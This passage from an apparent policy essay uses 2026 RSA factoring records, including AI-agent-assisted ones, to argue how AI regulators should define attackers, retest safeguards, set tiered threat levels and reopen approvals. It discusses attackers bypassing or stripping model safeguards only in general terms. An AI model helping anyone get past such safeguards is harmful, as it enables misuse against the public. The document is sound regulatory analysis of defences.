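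Public factoring records provide a check on the forecast. In 2020 the record was an 829-bit number. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set it, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to update recommended key sizes.

This approach worked well for 1,024-bit keys. McPherrin (2026) recalls in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the web abandoned them over a decade ago, and in September 2026 knew of nobody who had factored one. The usual minimum is now 2,048 bits. The US standards agency NIST plans to discourage RSA from 2030 and disallow it from 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA. Users have had years to prepare for those dates, but an indexed definition of the attacker can't give an AI developer that much notice.

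The factoring record rose twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit password, which would take up to 2⁷⁴ guesses. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

AI coding agents did much of the engineering. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how they adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics chips. Scientific American first reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts from Cognition's agent, Devin. Later accounts credit Devin with part of the work.

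The records look less alarming beside the standard estimate of how the work grows. For a number *N*, the best known method for ordinary computers takes roughly this many steps:

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, the 896-bit number took about seven times as much work as the 2020 record. A 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, and many organisations with large data centres could probably manage that. A 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number.

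The work behind the record grew sevenfold in six and a half years, doubling about every two and a half years. It would have to double about every three months for the same method to factor a 2,048-bit key by the end of 2035. The forecast of attackers' computing therefore had a wide margin, even after AI agents had produced two records in a month.

### When the forecast covers the wrong thing

The larger problem came from mathematics, which a forecast of computing doesn't cover. Later that September, researchers forged RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that in November the agents reduced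 the resources needed for such forgeries and for factoring 1,024-bit keys, though 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are also in the underlying mathematics. The statement doesn't name the affected methods. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another common method) was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

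The US National Security Agency (NSA) responded on 2 December by urging operators of national security systems to move to newer methods faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that these systems already had a deadline of 1 January. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, but now aim for the first half of 2027.

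End dates based on forecasts therefore work well when progress is steady but poorly when it comes from discoveries. AI attackers improve in both ways. Their computing gets cheaper fairly steadily, while Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved with a single new model. A licence should have an end date that the regulator can bring forward but not easily postpone.

Cryptographers also prepare for discoveries by making methods easy to replace. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that an AI-assisted attack on some of the newer methods is far beyond practical reach and requires a large quantum computer. The panel still expected the attack to improve, and recommended systems that let users quickly swap one method for another. It also encouraged combining methods that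 rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't defeat them all.

An AI developer can do the same with safeguards. A classifier that runs separately from the model is easier to replace than refusals trained into the model, and two classifiers built differently are less likely to share a weakness. A regulator could test how quickly a developer can replace a safeguard, because fast replacement reduces the harm from a poor forecast.

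### Changing a model that people already use

When a closed model no longer meets the definition, its developer can strengthen the safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw it. Stronger safeguards, such as adding a classifier or closing accounts sooner after repeated refusals, disrupt customers least. If that isn't enough, the developer could reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber features. Withdrawal stops misuse through the developer's own service, but the developer must still guard the weights or delete every copy, because a thief could use a withdrawn model as easily as a current one.

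The IAEA's guidance includes a useful way to speed this up. It recommends agreeing on several raised threat levels in advance, each with a set of extra measures that operators must take. An AI regulator could adopt something like this:

| Level | What has happened | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The latest test is still current | Keep the licensed safeguards |
| Raised | A new model does clearly better in the screening test | Lower the limit on attempts, increase monitoring and retest within 30 days |
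| High | The licensed model fails the retest | Restrict the affected abilities to vetted customers until the safeguards pass |
| Severe | Attackers can get past the safeguards at will, and the harm could be catastrophic | Suspend public access |

Developers would know the measures before they applied for a licence, and the regulator wouldn't have to negotiate them during an emergency. The measures would be less useful if the regulator raised the level after every release, because developers and customers might stop taking it seriously.

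The time these steps take determines how far ahead each test must look:

look-ahead = time between tests + time to decide + time to comply

With tests every six months, one month to decide and two months to comply, the safeguards should withstand the attackers expected nine months after each test. If the regulator instead reviewed licences every 18 months and took a year to decide and enforce changes, the safeguards would have to withstand the attackers expected two and a half years after each review. Faster procedures therefore let the regulator set a less demanding standard at the start.

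The formula fails for open-weight models because nobody can change or recall downloaded copies. Encrypted data has the same problem. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting it to decrypt later, and no new standard will protect the copies they hold.

For an open release, the regulator should assume that attackers will remove the model's safeguards. It should then assess what they could do with the model over the following years, including with agent software and training methods that don't exist yet. The model stops adding to the danger once equally capable models are freely available, or once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. This might take months for many software flaws and many years for biological weapons.

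The IAEA's advice on new nuclear facilities is a precedent. The agency suggests that states consider designing them to withstand stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because later upgrades are expensive. The case for doing this is stronger when later upgrades are impossible.

A strict standard for open release also has drawbacks. It can keep open-weight models from defenders, who use them too, and a US or European regulator can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model a month later. The regulator should count only the harm that refusing a release would prevent, which may be small if a similar model is about to come out anyway.

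### Whether current law lets a regulator reopen an approval

US nuclear law gives the regulator a clear power to do this. The NRC must normally carry out a formal backfit analysis before it imposes new requirements on existing plants, but not when it redefines how much protection counts as adequate. It used this exception for the 2007 rule. A licensed plant therefore can't object that it met the definition in force when it opened. The commission did agree with one critic that later changes to the restricted details of the attacker will need a documented evaluation.

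The European Union comes closest to such a power for AI. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Act doesn't license models, so the Commission has no approval to reopen. But Article 93 doesn't require the model itself to have changed, so better attackers could be grounds for action if they made the risk serious enough.

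Signatories to the EU's code of practice must update a model's safety report when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting its risks, which could include better attackers. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed. That exemption is reasonable for accidents, but it also removes the routine check when an unchanged model has become easier to misuse.

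In the United States, no federal law requires a licence for a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but not to get approval for a model. The bills now in Congress would let the government block the release of dangerous models, but might not let it reopen an approval. To allow that, a bill should state that the regulator can act after release and that an improvement in attackers' tools is a sufficient reason, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

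No British law requires approval of frontier models either. AISI tests them by agreement with their developers, so it can warn a developer that an old model has become easier to attack but can't order any change.

### Attackers above the line

Every definition leaves out some attackers whom no private company can stop. The IAEA recommends that each state decide which attackers the definition covers. Operators are mainly responsible for defending against those attackers and the state for defending against the rest, though operators may still have to help.

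For AI developers, the line currently falls somewhere below the strongest states, because Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer could stop them. The line shouldn't depend on methods that only states once had. The NRC's staff left out weapons that a foreign military was more likely to use than a terrorist group. That worked because terrorists rarely acquire such weapons, but zero-days no longer separate states from smaller groups as clearly. If the line excluded everyone who uses zero-days, developers would have to defend against fewer criminals as more of them learned to use zero-days. A regulator should instead raise the line when developers get better defences, as the NRC has reserved the right to do.

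The state also has to provide most of its help before an attack. Guards at a nuclear plant can try to hold off a stronger force until help arrives, but an AI attack that takes five hours could be over before a government team hears of it.

Governments already provide some of this help, such as public warnings about distillation and advice on preparing for AI attackers. A government could also tell developers about attacks that only its intelligence agencies can see, help them vet staff, and disrupt the servers and accounts that attackers use. Some of this would have to stay secret, so a regulator couldn't easily check whether the help was adequate.

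A government that accepts responsibility for dealing with these attackers should name the agency in charge, and developers should have to report signs of such an attack to that agency immediately. Otherwise a developer could design safeguards that don't cover state attackers while the government assumed the developer was dealing with them.
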